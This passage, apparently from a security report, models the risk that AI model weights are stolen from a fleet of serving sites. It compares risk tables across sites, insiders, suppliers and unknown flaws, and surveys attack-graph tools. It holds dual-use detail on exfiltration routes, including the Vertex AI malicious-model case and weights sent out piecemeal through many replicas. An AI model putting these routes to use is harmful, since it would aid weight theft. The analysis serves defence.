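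A missed patch or a tampered server, on the other hand, is specific to one machine. Real fleets have both kinds of risk, but counting by site is probably more accurate for a well-automated operator. It is also more practical, because an administrator can inspect four sites but can't separately judge the security of 1,000 replicas.

### How much depends on the assumed numbers

The next table changes the inputs. In the last column, one of the four sites is ten times as risky as the others.

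| Central risk | Risk per site | One site | Four sites | Ten sites | Four sites, one weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.039 | 0.068 | 0.083 |
| 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.118 | 0.144 | 0.158 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.065 |
| 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.026 |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.069 | 0.202 | 0.413 | 0.580 |

In every row, a fleet with one weak site is at greater risk than a fleet with six more sites, all of them good. The central risk doesn't change this comparison, because it affects both fleets equally. The result holds whenever the weak site is more than about seven times as risky as a good one, because the larger fleet has seven good sites in place of the weak one.

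The effect of the number of sites is far less certain. Going from four sites to ten adds 0.003 to the risk in the fourth row and 0.21 in the fifth. A developer that doesn't know its risk per site to within a factor of ten can't tell whether the six extra sites are a minor concern or the main one.

The best place to spend money also depends on the inputs. With the original numbers and four sites, central routes and sites contribute about equally to the total risk, so halving either the central risk or the risk at every site reduces the total to 0.030. With ten sites, halving the risk at every site reduces the total to 0.044, compared with 0.058 for halving the central risk.

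All these results treat sites as independent. If any error that exposed one site exposed them all, the risk for four or ten good sites would be 0.025, the same as for one. The risk for a fleet with one owner and one set of procedures is probably somewhere between 0.025 and the figures in the table.

The risk also depends on how the attacker chooses a route. *HAVE* (2026) describes a system for testing which machines in a network are really exploitable, and its attacker picks the path that takes the least effort. An attacker like this might try the central routes and only the weakest site. Adding good sites would then leave the risk at 0.025, but adding one weak site would raise it to 0.069. This assumption also leaves the case for fixing or closing weak sites intact, but it removes the case against adding good ones.

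### Spare capacity and demand

The 2017 study's measure of availability, the expected share of servers running, doesn't work for a fleet of interchangeable replicas. If each site is down 1 per cent of the time, that share is 0.99 with one site, four sites or ten. It would still be 0.99 if the developer removed half the replicas, although many users would lose the service. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't consider how well each design handles clients' requests, and suggest adding a model of queues.

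A developer needs to know whether enough replicas remain to meet demand when a site fails. Suppose demand requires 1,000 working replicas, and the developer wants to be able to lose any one site without turning users away. Spreading the replicas evenly gives these results:

| Sites | Replicas needed | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No number is enough | 0.025 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 1,336 | 0.039 |
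| 9 | 1,125 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 1,120 | 0.068 |

With a second site, the service can survive the loss of one. The second site also cuts the expected time with no service from 88 hours a year to 53 minutes, if sites fail independently. The tenth site saves only five replicas, yet it adds nearly as much risk of theft as the second did. Reliability is therefore a poor reason to add a tenth site, but a developer may still want one because a government customer requires a site in its own country or because the other nine have no spare electricity.

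Adding sites also can't prevent an outage caused by something the sites share, such as a faulty update. Attacks can cause outages too. *Security-Aware Availability Modeling of a 5G-MEC System* (2024) models a mobile network with small computing centres near its users. Including attacks in the model reduced the predicted availability more than including failed connections did. But the 2017 study calculated break-ins and downtime separately, so an attack in its model never takes a server out of service.

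A fleet needs most of its replicas to meet peak demand. If the busiest hour requires 900 of the original 1,000 replicas, the developer can remove 100 without turning requests away. Removing them leaves the risk at 0.039 when counted by site and lowers it to 0.038 when counted by replica. Closing a good site lowers the risk to 0.035 but leaves one in six requests unanswered at the busiest time. Closing the weak site removes the same capacity but cuts the risk from 0.083 to 0.035. If the three remaining sites have enough room and power, the developer can move the closed site's 250 replicas there and keep the full capacity, with no added risk when counted by site.

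### Which assumptions hold for weights

The calculations so far have replaced several assumptions of the server method. This table compares the main ones with what is true of a fleet.

| Assumption in the 2017 study | Does it hold for weights? | What a fleet graph needs |
|---|---|---|
| Each server is a separate obstacle | Only for faults peculiar to one machine | Risks for the fleet, each cloud and each site |
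| The target is a database behind other servers | No, every replica and stored copy is a target | Many targets joined by OR |
| The attacker uses known vulnerabilities | No, the strongest attackers also have unknown ones | An allowance for unknown flaws |
| The attacker starts outside | Only for some attackers | Starting points for staff and suppliers |
| The operator patches once a month | No, attackers may exploit a flaw within days | The time until the last replica has the patch |
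| The attack ends when the attacker controls the target | No, except for some insiders | A further step for getting the weights out |

The last row affects some routes more than others. An intruder on a serving machine still has to send the weights out, but an employee who can make an approved copy may not face that obstacle. Brown and colleagues begin their analysis with the intruder already on the machine. If output limits stopped only thieves who used the shared flaw in the serving software, and nine in ten of those, the total risk for four good sites would fall only from 0.039 to 0.031. Shared limits would also have to account for a thief who sends parts of the model through many replicas at once.

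The patching assumption is a problem for the graph as well as the fleet, because a graph made at the start of the month could miss the flaw that matters most by the end of it. Ge and colleagues say that an analyst should rebuild both of their models whenever something changes, such as when a new vulnerability is discovered. *Demand-Driven Vulnerability Detection for Cloud Security Posture Management* (2026) reports that attack-graph research, including work on clouds, still produces graphs in batches and doesn't address the delay between when a flaw is disclosed and when someone writes a rule to detect it.

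The fleet graph also covers only copies that serve the public. RAND considers four other settings: training, research, the developer's own internal use, and customers' premises. Adding one neglected backup with the earlier 20 per cent chance of theft would raise the fleet's total from 0.039 to 0.23, a much larger effect than any change to the number of good sites in the example.

### Insiders and suppliers

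Ge and colleagues place their attacker outside the network, and so do Alavizadeh and colleagues in their cloud of up to 400 virtual machines. But RAND says that developers at SL3 must assume attackers have unexpected access or abilities, perhaps because they are insiders. Five of the 38 attack methods RAND lists work mainly through people, including bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, though they disagreed about how feasible many of the methods are.

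An analyst can include insiders in the graph by starting some attack paths inside the network. Staff who can copy the weights from central storage add to the central risk, which depends on how many such people there are and how many must agree to a copy, not on the number of replicas. Technicians add to the risk of the site where they work. If a site had 30 technicians, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of helping a thief, together they would account for 0.003 of its assumed risk of 0.005.

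The two-person rule shows how hard it is to choose a probability for staff. The calculated risk of 0.02 per cent holds only if the two employees give in independently. Someone who takes over the approval system, or who deceives both employees with the same false request, has to succeed only once. The 0.005 assumed for staff allows for failures of this kind, but there is no good evidence for that particular figure.

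Suppliers can be a central risk, a site risk or something in between. A company that maintains the cooling at one datacentre is a site risk, and RAND includes air conditioners in the supply chain that an SL3 developer should monitor. A supplier of serving software can affect the whole fleet. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) warns that compromising a widely used gateway library can put malicious code in the path of every request.

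A cloud provider often runs several of a developer's sites but not all of them. Suppose each provider adds a risk of 0.005 that affects all the sites it runs. Four good sites would then have a total risk of 0.044 with one provider and 0.059 with four. A model based only on the number of sites would not show this difference.

 

The security company Palo Alto Networks found two flaws in Vertex AI, Google Cloud's machine-learning platform. Its researchers could take all the other fine-tuned models by deploying a malicious model, without attacking each one separately. Google has since fixed the flaws. The case shows how a weakness in a shared platform can act as a central route, though it isn't evidence about frontier model weights.

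### Unknown vulnerabilities

Recent attack-graph work still often omits flaws that only the attacker knows about. The attacker in *HAVE* has exploits only for published flaws, and the paper advises operators of critical infrastructure to get separate warnings about unknown ones.

Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2013), in *k-Zero Day Safety*, assume that nobody can measure how likely an unknown flaw is, so they count how many different unknown flaws an attacker would need to reach the target. The smallest such number is k, and a larger k means a safer network.

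In their example, an attacker wants to control an internal machine behind a firewall. Both that machine and a more exposed one run ssh, a program for logging in remotely. One unknown flaw in ssh is enough to break into the exposed machine and then the internal one, so k is 1. If the administrator blocks outsiders from using ssh on the exposed machine, the attacker needs a second flaw to get in, and k rises to 2.

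Wang and colleagues count a flaw once however many machines have it, so their method suits identical replicas. If a malicious request can exploit the serving software directly, k is 1 whether there is one replica or a thousand. But k is also 1 if the developer uses three unrelated versions of the software, so the measure can't show the added risk of giving the attacker three programs in which to look for a flaw.

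Wang and colleagues list backups among the measures that can raise k, which makes sense if the attacker has to destroy every copy. A thief needs only one copy, so a backup can't raise k for theft and may lower it.

The number of unknown flaws an attacker needs falls to zero when the attacker is an employee who can copy the weights without help, because the method treats an insider's access as given. To show the benefit of requiring a second person's approval, an analyst would have to count the people an attack needs as well as the flaws.

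### What cluster tools can already map

Size alone no longer rules out drawing an attack graph of a fleet. Datadog says that KubeHound can build the graph for a cluster of 100,000 containers in less than 30 minutes. How hard a graph is to build depends mainly on how much detail it records.

Li and Hale (2025) used a supercomputing cluster to generate a graph in which each point describes the security of an entire network (*Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters*). For 150 computers, a fifth of them vulnerable, the graph had 5.9 million points and 56.6 million arrows. A graph that recorded which of 1,000 replicas an attacker controlled could have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ points, a number with 302 digits. Recording only how many replicas the attacker controls at each of four sites reduces this to about 4 billion, and recording only whether the attacker has reached the weights at each site reduces it to 16. The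 16-point graph is enough to calculate the chance that an attacker reaches the weights, but not how quickly the attacker could send them out.

Other researchers already group machines this way. *Integrating Network and Attack Graphs for Service-Centric Impact Analysis* (2025) groups the steps of an attack by the service they affect and chooses one machine to represent each service. *CISAF* (Liang, Mirkovic and Kocoloski, 2025) combines components with identical functions in its analysis of SPHERE, a shared research cluster. Some of its attack paths start on machines that users legitimately control, so the analysis also covers a kind of insider.

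Liang and colleagues used a language model to draft their graphs, and one of the authors checked the results. The reviewer disagreed with 124 of the 226 attack techniques the model marked as exposed, but with only 5 of the 222 it marked as protected. Such drafts could save time, but an operator who trusted them would spend time on many weaknesses that don't exist.

Current tools also handle permissions well. IBM's *Bloodhound-Kube* can trace a path from a compromised container to a stored password, and from there to permission to start new programs with greater privileges. An attacker could use such a path to start an extra replica. The tool doesn't yet model network connections in depth, and links to identities in the surrounding cloud are still in development.

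*Does Runtime Topology Context Improve LLM-Generated Kubernetes Security Patches?* (2026) describes another system, which builds its graph from the requests that services actually send each other. This method helps in a fleet that changes hourly, but the graph could miss a connection that operators use only when they release a new model, which is when the full weights move.

The target would also need to change. In its 2023 release, KubeHound searched for paths to full control of a cluster. A thief only needs to reach any container that can read a full copy of the weights, so a cluster with no path to full control could still have a short path to the weights.

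The largest gap may be in access rather than software. IBM notes that its tool can map only what the account running it has permission to see. A developer could map its own sites today, but it can't enter the Bedrock accounts that hold its models, so its cloud partners would have to share their own maps to complete a graph of the whole fleet.
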